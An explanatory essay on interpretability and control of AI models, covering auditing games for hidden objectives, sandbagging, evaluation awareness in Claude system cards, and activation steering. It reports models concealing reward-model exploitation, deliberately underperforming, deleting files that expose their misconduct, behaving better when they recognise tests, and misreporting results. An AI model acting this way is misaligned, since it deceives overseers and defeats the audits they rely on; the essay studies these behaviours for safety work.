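Both kinds of autoencoder have another limitation, one familiar to control engineers. They are trained to minimise the average error over all activations, with no extra weight on the ones that matter for safety. Suppose a feature appears in one activation vector in 10,000, and ignoring it raises the squared error there from 0.3 to 0.8 of the usual variation. The overall share of variation explained falls only from 0.7 to 0.69995. Training would therefore do little to preserve the feature, even if it marked the start of every serious failure. Developers can train a probe to detect a specific feature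 that matters for safety, but they must already know what to look for.

### Searching for a planted objective

One way to compare the tools is to hide something in an AI model and see which tools help people find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score well with a reward model, a program that grades answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited biases that this further training had not covered, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not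 just a list of habits.

Four teams investigated the AI model without knowing this, and three of them found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders and adversarial prompts, among other methods. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success at this task depended crucially on access to the training data, which included the documents about the fictitious study.

They therefore repeated the exercise with AI agents as the auditors and gave some agents no training data. To win, an agent had to establish that the AI model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models. Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the AI model's activations and found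 that they labelled the habit as a known reward model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

This is a clear improvement, but the best tool still missed the objective at least 85% of the time, in an AI model known to have one. Suppose an audit finds an existing objective 13% of the time and never reports a false one. For the developer who thinks there is a 5% chance of a hidden objective, an audit that finds nothing would lower that estimate only to 4.4%. Ten such audits would lower it to 1.3%, provided that they failed for unrelated reasons.

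Repeated audits might easily fail for the same reason, such as examining the wrong layer of the network. When the researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The layer that worked was just before the midpoint, and the researchers chose it because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. Without that hint, an auditor could keep choosing the wrong layer.

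The auditor's assumptions also affected the results. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the fictitious study, did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with full access seemed to assume that misbehaviour came from the later stages of training, and spent most of their effort there.

Other exercises have varied what is hidden. One collection contains 56 AI models with hidden behaviours, some of them trained to resist disclosing those behaviours. Anthropic has also run a blind audit on three versions of an internal AI model that it trained to sabotage the company by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. The sabotage occurred when Anthropic's staff used the models internally, and the models generally behaved normally elsewhere, so an auditor who tested them in the wrong setting might have seen little of it. The company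 describes the sabotage as overt because it did not train the models to hide from auditors.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) applied the exercise to sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five AI models, some of which would underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. Britain's AI Security Institute reports that probes and sparse autoencoders helped, but that they were fragile and sometimes failed to flag a model that was sandbagging. It concludes that current methods may not detect sandbagging reliably. The sandbagging models in this exercise performed at their full ability only when given a password. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons would probably have to reason about when to do it, which might make it easier to catch.

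### When the AI model recognises the test

The second of the four conditions for relying on a partial design model was that tests resemble use. An AI model that recognises a test can break this condition even if the test copies real use closely in every other respect. Let a be the share of tests that the AI model recognises. Then

measured bad behaviour = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't).

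Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time in the rest. Its measured rate of misbehaviour would be 1%. In ordinary use, which it would rarely mistake for a test, the rate would be close to 5%.

To correct for this, a developer has to know how often the AI model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Asking the model is not enough, because it may not report that it recognises a test. Anthropic has tried to measure both by examining its models' internal activity, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

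### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers compared an early version of the AI model with the final one to find sparse autoencoder features that had become more active. They did not set out to look for evaluation awareness, but on tests of misbehaviour, several of the features whose activity increased most were related to fake or fictional content. One test used 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give the AI model an opportunity to do something unethical. On this test, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the features could not simply be reflecting suspicions that the AI model had already written down. Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary documents.

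They then ran the honeypots again while suppressing one direction at a time. The 14 directions were the four features from this search, six others that looked related, and four from contrasting prompts, including the pair about testing and conversation. With nothing suppressed, the AI model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of its responses. Suppressing any one of the 14 made it mention tests less. The largest rise in misbehaviour was the one described earlier, from 0% to roughly 8%. For most of the other directions, the model misbehaved in 5% of scenarios or fewer.

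Suppressing any features strongly enough might make an AI model behave badly, so the researchers also suppressed ten random features by the same amount. This produced no misbehaviour and a smaller drop in mentions of testing. That is good evidence that the choice of features contributed to the result, although the largest effect was one of 14 results, and each came from only 100 scenarios.

In one scenario, the AI model worked for a company and could delete files that would expose its own misconduct. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. With the direction for testing suppressed, it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. It didn't reason about whether it should, which is unusual when AI models misbehave of their own accord. Anthropic says the intervention may have damaged the model's reasoning somewhat, or put it into a mode where it takes every available action.

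The effect depended heavily on the scenario. In 50 prompts that invited the AI model to sabotage research, it mentioned testing every time, and suppression led to misbehaviour in a few percent of cases. In a test about financial crimes, the model mentioned testing only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, with or without suppression.

Suppressing a feature shows what happens when researchers interfere, but the feature might still matter little in normal operation. To check, the team collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often, and tried to predict the bad ones from the strength of the four features. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the prediction was better than chance but weak, so most of the variation in the model's behaviour came from something other than these features.

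Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also improved for other reasons. Even with its awareness of tests suppressed, it misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots with no intervention. The company adds that the model need not have been deceptive, because noticing a test might have reminded it of its principles. That could be true, but the model still wouldn't get that reminder in ordinary use.

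Outside testers faced the same problem, and they had no access to the model's internals. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic chose not to publish full results from some of its most extreme scenarios for its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because it did not trust them to represent how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

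### The Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was better than earlier models at telling tests from real use but mentioned being tested less often. This made it harder to know what to conclude when an AI model didn't mention being tested. The AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research and found no instance of it. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when testers showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the two older models. When shown a single evaluation, it recognised it 45.5% of the time, about three times as often as Sonnet 4.5.

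Apollo Research had access to early versions of Opus 4.6 for a few days in January. It saw no severe misalignment but a lot of openly stated evaluation awareness, and decided it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments. It gave no formal assessment and said its testing should not count as evidence either way.

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment with four directions derived from contrasting prompts. It used directions from pairs unrelated to safety as controls, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Only the direction for testing versus conversation had much effect. When Anthropic suppressed that direction, Opus 4.6 cooperated more often with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Its overall rate of misaligned behaviour rose above the normal rate for Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. In three more extreme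 scenarios, including one about blackmail, the rate stayed near zero throughout. Suppression also made no difference on two sets of biology questions, so there was no sign that the AI model had been holding back knowledge.

The increase has at least two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests. In that case, it would also run this check on real requests, and the suppression removed a safeguard that normally works. Anthropic leaves both possibilities open, and an experiment that only suppresses the feature can't distinguish between them.

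The suppression was also incomplete. In the blackmail scenario, researchers used a tool much like a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations at 50 random tokens of each response. If any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test, they counted the response as aware. Suppression nearly eliminated spoken awareness. It also substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the rate remained fairly high. So even the steered runs did not test an AI model that believed its situation was real.

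Another part of the audit shows that a feature's label can easily mislead. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which suggested a deliberate lie. But when the researchers traced which features had produced the answer, they found that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and had relied on that more than on the tool's output. The deception features became active after the model had written the wrong report, as if it were registering a discrepancy. A probe for deception would have raised an alarm about a report that was in fact false, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the model was deliberately lying.

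Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6 across 16 tests of safety and capability. They found it in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They found it in 26% of transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts for eleven tests to sound more like real requests, awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven.

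They regard these figures as useful for comparing one test with another, but not as estimates of how often the AI model believes it is in a test. The figures depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware. If each description had a one in 1,000 chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the rule would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts as aware. It can also undercount. In the blackmail scenario, the measured figure was lower than the share of responses that openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom fell near the mention.

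### Newer system cards

Later system cards suggest that awareness has kept growing. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The 43% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November compares with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, cheema reports. The equation above still needs an estimate of how awareness changes behaviour, and none of these figures provides one.

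An outside experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a programming task on which AI models often cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and covers one line on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 on this task under an obvious label would have seen about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without one.

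The transcripts nearly misled peralice too. Fable 5.2's account of its work sounded so honest that the automatic grader at first seemed to have accused it wrongly. A closer reading showed that the numbers the model claimed to use were slightly different from the ones in its code.

The safest response for a developer is to make tests more realistic, as Anthropic concluded from the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested is a useful second check, but it puts the model in an unusual internal state, so it doesn't match normal use either. A developer can at least see whether the two methods agree.

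### How a missing feature would show

An audit may find several features that matter and still miss the most important one. Sometimes there are signs of this. The known features may predict behaviour poorly, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, or the behaviour may persist when researchers suppress those features. Two tools may give different results, as when the natural language autoencoder detected the idea of reward model bias and the sparse autoencoder did not. Auditors may also fail to find something a colleague planted, which reveals a blind spot before it matters.

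We can only use these signs if we have something to compare the readings with. A feature that activates only in rare circumstances causes no unexplained behaviour in the tests, because it has not yet activated.

Ecologists estimate how many animals they have not seen using a method that also shows why counting discoveries doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one team finds 20 safety-relevant features in an AI model, a second team working independently finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's features. If it also found half of all the features, the total is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing.

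This works only if every feature is about equally easy to find. If both teams read the same layer with the same kind of tool, there could be another hundred features that neither team could ever detect. Those features wouldn't change either list, so the estimate would still be five.

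## Changing behaviour through a few features

Once researchers have found a feature that goes with a behaviour, they can try to change the behaviour by adjusting the feature. The arithmetic of steering is simple, as the toy case with three activations showed. Choosing the direction, layer and strength takes more work, as does finding out what else the change affects.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, went through these steps for 67 behaviours, from concise answers to the detection of harmful intent, on three open AI models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They built each direction in the usual way, from a difference of averages, and scaled it to length 1. During steering, the activation vector h at one layer becomes

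h + α × n × v,

where v is the direction, α is the strength, and n adjusts for the fact that activations are larger at some layers than at others.

The steering layer was chosen from near the middle of the range of layers at which steering reliably changed behaviour. In the smallest AI model, this was layer 16 of 34. Very early layers may not represent the concept yet, and after a very late layer there is little computation left for steering to influence.

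The strength has an upper limit, because too strong a push turns the text into nonsense. Ong and colleagues used the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) instead rejected any combination of layer and strength that noticeably changed the AI model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions.

Finally, to measure the results, Ong and colleagues generated four answers at each of five steering strengths for 96 prompts, and had another AI model score every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They fitted a straight line to the scores against strength. For example, if the score for concision rises by 0.3 for each unit of strength, and the usable range is two units wide, steering can change concision by 0.6 points. In each AI model tested, at least 15 of the 67 behaviours did not reliably change even when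 steering targeted them.

### One feature and 129 questions

Changing a single feature is sometimes enough to change a model's behaviour. In 2024, researchers found that refusal in many chat models depended largely on one direction in each model's activations. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a feature involved in role-playing as a child. Claude Haiku normally answers "How old are you?" by explaining that it is an AI, but strengthening this feature can change its answer.

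In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, the same team (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

The AI model apparently still represented which answers were correct, because a feature that marks correct answers was more active on the correct choice than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. The problem lay in certain attention heads, which normally find the correct choice and carry its letter forward. An attention head weights each earlier position by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from that earlier position. After a harmful statement, a feature labelled "refuse and redirect" affected the query, and features for harmful phrases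 affected the keys. Together they lowered the heads' attention to the correct choice.

Turning down the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%, or about 120 of the 129 questions. Goel and colleagues did this without knowing how the AI model works out the answers or recognises harm.

They did have to pick the right feature, though, because the feature for detecting harm did not reliably control the response to it. Turning that feature down on the correct answer did not consistently solve the problem. Turning it up on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%, but they had to steer at earlier layers and at more of them. They suggest that the network may assess harm in many places and then combine the results, so that suppressing one harm feature leaves the others active.

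The team describes these results as preliminary. The experiment also removed a safeguard, since the steered AI model gives correct answers to people who have said they intend harm. The refuse-and-redirect feature seems to play a similar role when the AI model responds to a request for a fake invoice by offering a template for a genuine one, so suppressing the feature everywhere would probably weaken other safeguards too.

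### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Developers can also edit an AI model's weights, which makes a change permanent. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) found that a method for locating facts in a network did not predict where editing would work best. To locate a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, researchers garble the input, restore the original activations at one layer at a time, and see which layer brings back the right answer. Hase and colleagues got better results by editing parts of the network other than those the method identified.

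Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit can work by outweighing the old answer at a later layer, without changing the part of the model that produced it. The helicopter's dampers likewise countered the vibration without changing the rotor that caused it.

The result also weakens a common kind of evidence for where a concept is located. Many researchers had edited the proposed location and shown that behaviour changed. Hase and colleagues point out that this alone doesn't show that the edit had to be made there, or that it was the best place to make it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) also examines how much a successful edit reveals about where a behaviour is located. It reveals very little if edits in several other places would have worked just as well.

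### Detecting without controlling

A similar gap can separate the direction that detects a behaviour from the one that controls it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small AI model, Gemma 2-2B, about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". It made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet a probe on its activations could tell invented entities from real ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. (AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen invented entity a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5.)

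The cosine between a direction that detects invented entities and one that makes the AI model decline to answer was 0.12. A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose that refusal depends only on how far the activations move along the refusal direction. Steering with a push of size 1 along the detection direction then moves them only 0.12 along the refusal direction. To match the effect of a push of size 1 along the refusal direction, the push would have to be 1/0.12, or about 8.3. The part of that push at right angles to the refusal direction would have a size of √(8.33² − 1), also about 8.3, and could change any other behaviour that depends on the directions it moves along.

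When Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma for a piece of data, it always put formatting marks around the data. One direction both distinguished answers with the marks from answers without them and, when added to the activations, removed the marks every time. The detecting and steering directions coincided here because they were the same vector. A separate format detector, built from activations, was almost at right angles to that vector. The researchers conclude that developers cannot use the cosine between the two directions to predict whether a behaviour will be easy to steer.

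The cosine of 0.12 may also partly reflect how they built the directions. They built each one by contrasting the network's output vectors for two short lists of words. For detection, they contrasted openings such as "Unfortunately" and "I" with others such as "Paris" and "The". For refusal, they contrasted words such as "cannot" and "I" with others such as "Yes" and "The". The two directions share "I" and "The" on matching sides and "It" on opposite sides. If the words' vectors were all equally long and otherwise unrelated, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. That could help explain why the cosine was similar in all four AI models they compared, ranging from 0.12 to 0.20.

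The evidence for a gap doesn't depend on that number. Galeone and colleagues built a second detector from activations, without using word lists. It also separated real from invented entities perfectly, and its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.06. Steering the AI model along the detector's direction made it refuse less often and make up more answers.

The linear calculation is only a rough guide, however. In a test with 20 easier invented entities, a push along the first detection direction raised refusals from 12 to 17. A push of the same strength along the refusal direction, with its detection component removed, raised them from 12 to 16. If refusal depended on only one direction, the second push should have worked far better. In a harder test, a push along a direction tilted 15 degrees from detection towards refusal raised refusals of plausible-sounding inventions from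 13% to 60%, with one mistaken refusal in 55 questions about real things.

In another experiment, steering failed more clearly. People's willingness to gamble depends partly on whether an earlier loss exists only on paper or has been settled. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in the AI model Gemma 3 4B that distinguishes settled outcomes from open ones, even on prompts they had not used to find it. They steered the model along this direction while asking it to wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at all five strengths they tried. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed towards "settled" or towards "open". If the direction had controlled the wager, reversing the push should have reversed the change.

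At a strength of 100, the direction did increase how often the AI model labelled situations as settled, from 14% to 20%. Perhaps the model's wagers didn't depend much on whether an outcome was settled.

Two features can be active on the same prompt but lead to entirely different later features, so that only one of them affects the answer. According to an article in Transformer Circuits Thread, tracing these later features makes it somewhat easier to predict which of the two will have an effect when steered. Knowing a little about the mechanism around a feature may therefore be more useful than having a better probe.

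Robotics research provides evidence on the other side. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, studied three AI models that predict both what a robot should do and how the scene will change. They compared activations from normal conditions with activations from disturbed ones, such as a shifted camera. The two groups of activations separated clearly in two of the models, and steering worked well there. In the third model they separated poorly and steering had little effect.

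The measure of separation was strict. It used only three dimensions, because a straight boundary can separate almost any two groups when there are thousands of dimensions and few examples. A feature that stands out this clearly may be easier to steer with than one that a probe can find only by using thousands of dimensions, but three AI models are too few to establish a rule.

### Steering with feedback

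Ordinary steering is open-loop control, meaning that it changes a feature without measuring it first, and this can go badly wrong. Siu and colleagues note that adding the refusal direction to make an AI model safer causes it to refuse every request, including harmless ones. A control engineer would measure the feature and correct only the shortfall. In a neural network, this correction can happen from one layer to the next, with layers in place of time steps.

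Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, adapted the PID controller, a type that engineers use widely in industry. The letters stand for its three terms: proportional, integral and derivative. At each layer k, let r(k) be the average activations from wanted examples minus the average from unwanted ones. The steering vector is then

u(k) = P × r(k) + I × (sum of r over earlier layers) + D × (r(k) − r(k − 1)),

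where P, I and D are numbers that the researchers choose. The first term responds to the current gap. The second builds up if the gap persists, like the integral action that removed the heated plate's remaining error. The third reduces overshoot. Suppose the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6 to 0.4 over three layers, and P, I and D are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The push at the third layer is 0.4 + 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.55. Nguyen and colleagues show that several common steering methods amount to using the first term alone.

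On prompts that tend to lead to offensive text, the method cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.5% on Gemma 2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% on Llama 3-8B. The best of the older methods reached 0.7% and 1.2%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the average gap stays bounded if the proportional term makes it shrink from layer to layer and the integral term is not too strong. The integral term cancels only the part of a disturbance that steering can reach.

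But the researchers compute r(k) as an average over a fixed set of examples before anyone uses the steered AI model, so it doesn't respond to the current prompt. For this reason, *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) describes PID steering as effectively open loop. The paper's own controller measures the activations on every run.

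It starts from a design model of the network. Around the average activations of the wanted examples, they treat each layer as linear:

next deviation ≈ A × current deviation + push.

A is the layer's Jacobian, the same kind of table that the Jacobian lens uses. Computing it for every prompt would be too slow, so they compute it once for each layer and reuse it. This works only if the Jacobian is similar from prompt to prompt. They measured this similarity in Gemma 2-2B on a scale from 0 to 1. In the early and late layers, it was about 0.8 for unrelated prompts, but in the middle layers it was around 0.5 even for prompts on the same subject. The design model is therefore least accurate in the middle layers, where researchers often steer.

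The controller is a linear quadratic regulator, which chooses pushes to minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared pushes. The calculation is short if each layer has only one activation. Suppose that a layer multiplies a deviation x by 1.1 and that both weights are 1. The last push, u, must minimise

(1.1x + u)² + u²,

which gives u = −0.55x. One layer earlier, the same method gives −0.68x. The controller corrects harder there because any deviation it leaves will add to the cost at both of the following layers.

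With thousands of activations, the push becomes

(target − v · h) × Kv,

where v · h is the feature's current reading and K is a matrix that plays the part of 0.55. If the reading is already on target, the controller does nothing, and if the reading is too high, it pushes back.

In a toxicity test, the linear quadratic controller cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.18% on Gemma 2-2B, and from 3.3% to 0.12% on the larger Qwen 2.5-14B. PID steering reached 0.86% on Gemma and gave no improvement on Qwen. A PID controller that measured the activations during each run did better, at 0.80% and 0.60%, which suggests that live measurement accounts for part of the gain. The linear quadratic controller changed MMLU scores by only about a point.

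Making answers more truthful reduced general performance more. On Qwen 2.5-32B, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55 to 85, but the MMLU score fell from 83 to 75. The controller minimises the size of its pushes, but even a small push can damage an ability that its calculation leaves out.

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the activations can stray from their intended path. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a disturbance grows by 10% per layer. A push of −0.55x at every layer changes the growth factor from 1.1 to 0.55, so earlier disturbances shrink at each layer. If the design model's inaccuracy adds a new error of up to 0.1 at each layer, the accumulated error can never exceed 0.1/(1 − 0.55), or about 0.22.

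This guarantee holds only if each layer's departure from the linear approximation stays within a limit, which the researchers estimated from sampled runs. The resulting bound held in ten test runs on one AI model. The proof also assumes a controller that responds to every deviation in the activations, but the steering formula above responds to a single reading.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to the reading, not to the model's behaviour. Suppose v were Galeone's second detector, which recognised invented entities perfectly but led to more made-up answers when used for steering. A controller could hold the detector's reading exactly on target and still make the model less truthful.

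### What else changes

Steering often has side effects even when it works. When Ong and colleagues steered one behaviour, between a third and a half of the other behaviours also changed (22 to 33 on average). A typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, but the largest exceeded one point. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so merely disturbing the network did not cause the side effects.

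One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make answers more elaborate or more terse, and many other behaviours changed with it. When the researchers removed this pattern, roughly half of the side effects remained almost unchanged.

Safety behaviours can change much more. Siu and colleagues steered three AI models to suppress refusal, reduce bias or reduce hallucination, and tested them in nine areas of safety. Social behaviours such as flattering the user worsened by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal worsened common-sense moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' agreement with political statements by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

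The summary of each intervention's side effects is the square root of the average squared change in the scores. A developer who looked only at this summary could miss a serious problem, because if one of nine scores falls by 30 points and the other eight stay the same, the result is only 10.

Side effects also grow with the strength of steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two AI models, using topics and writing styles as targets. Every method that acted on activations and had a stronger effect than a purpose-written prompt also did more damage. On Gemma 2-9B, for example, one of the strongest methods raised the target score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but the average loss across eleven measures of side effects was 12% of the measure's range.

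Testing steering in only one language can hide some of the damage it does. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma 2-2B with a simple difference of averages and tested it on prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The effect on the target was 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages. But scores for how well answers addressed the question fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, so testing only in English would have missed more than half of that loss.

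Steering is also poorly suited to precise instructions. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested goals at three levels of detail, from expressing autonomy in general to using the phrase "self-authored". On Gemma 2-9B, steering with a difference of averages scored 2.76 out of 4 on the broadest goals and 0.07 on the most specific, while prompting scored around 3 at every level. Steering vectors may therefore be a poor way to enforce very specific safety rules, such as never revealing a particular password.

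These comparisons favour prompting, but they assume the AI model does what the prompt asks. Safety researchers often want to use steering because they can't rely on that. For instance, telling an AI model to ignore that it might be in a test might only draw its attention to the test. An auditor who needs to suppress evaluation awareness may have to use steering and accept some side effects.

Developers have used the cosine between two steering directions to predict side effects, on the assumption that similar directions have similar effects. In Ong's experiments, the cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and a low cosine with the refusal direction was no evidence that steering would leave refusal behaviour unchanged.

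The cosine between two steering directions can fail to predict their side effects, partly because those effects can have opposite signs. On Gemma 3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine is the same whichever direction comes first, so it can't predict both results.

Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better with a small design model of the layers just after the steering. They fitted a matrix W on ordinary text, without steering, to estimate the activations a few layers later. They also trained a probe, r, for each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted side effect is r · (Wv). The prediction includes W because the layers in between can move a feature to a different position, as in the Jacobian lens example, so a probe at right angles to v can still register the full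 effect.

Fitting this design model took about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary answers per AI model, whereas measuring all the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered answers. For the tenth of side effects it predicted would be largest, the design model was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common result. A developer could use these predictions to decide which behaviours to test first, but would still have to run the tests.

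## Checking that the understanding survives change

The third condition is that the plant does not change faster than engineers can re-measure it. A heated plate behaves much the same from year to year, but an AI model changes when researchers intervene in it, when developers train it further and when a successor replaces it. Any of these changes can make earlier findings about its features outdated.

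### Compensation after an intervention

An intervention on one part of a network can also change what other parts contribute, through the self-repair mentioned earlier. Researchers found an early case in GPT-2 small, in the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. When they disabled the attention heads that normally supply the name, backup heads contributed more.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport someone plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on a different prompt. At middle layers, the rest of the network restored about 70% of the loss in the answer's score. Part of this came from later attention layers, which raised the same answer's score more than before. The rest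 came from late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads in several families of AI models, using ordinary text. They define self-repair as

change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes removing a head raised the score.

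Some of the repair comes from rescaling, even if no other component behaves differently. Before a network turns its final vector into scores, it divides the vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the vector, so dividing by its smaller size enlarges what is left. Suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling makes everything else 2% larger. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect might account for 30% of self-repair. They doubt that self-repair as a whole has a single clear explanation.

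Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four AI models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. They then varied that signal in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its exact reverse (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the correct verdict. For 68 of them, the results fitted a straight line:

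support = own contribution + γ × λ.

Suppose a component's own contribution is 1 and its γ is −3. In normal operation its support is −2, so it works against the verdict. If researchers remove the signal, λ becomes 0 and the support rises to +1. The component seems to have switched on as a backup, but its γ hasn't changed. A real backup would have stayed at −2 until the signal fell below some level and then switched on. Of the 68 components, 52 had a negative γ. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted well at two strengths in between.

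If this account is right, it makes control easier, because a design model can include a fixed coupling. Ahmad and colleagues could estimate from the weights alone which components had the strongest couplings, but not whether a coupling was positive or negative. They studied only one-word verdicts, and nobody knows whether the same rule holds for a long course of action.

Researchers can also look for the backups directly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main components first and then searches for others that have become more important. In the Mary and John task, adding these backups to the known circuit reduced a measure of the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. About half of the gap remained, even though the AI model is very small and researchers have studied it for years.

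### Recovery during steering

AI models can also recover from steering in the middle of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards human body positions. It began by writing about standing and sitting, then said it had made a mistake and switched to probability while the steering was still on.

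Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. None of the nearly 7,900 responses without steering contained a restart. Instructing Llama to get back on track after any digression raised its rate to 14.8%.

Much of Llama's self-correction under steering could be ordinary proofreading. It corrected itself at least as often when it was given an off-topic opening and no steering. But recent on-topic text explained only about half of the quality of what Llama wrote after correcting itself under steering. The figures also leave out any recovery without an explicit correction in the text.

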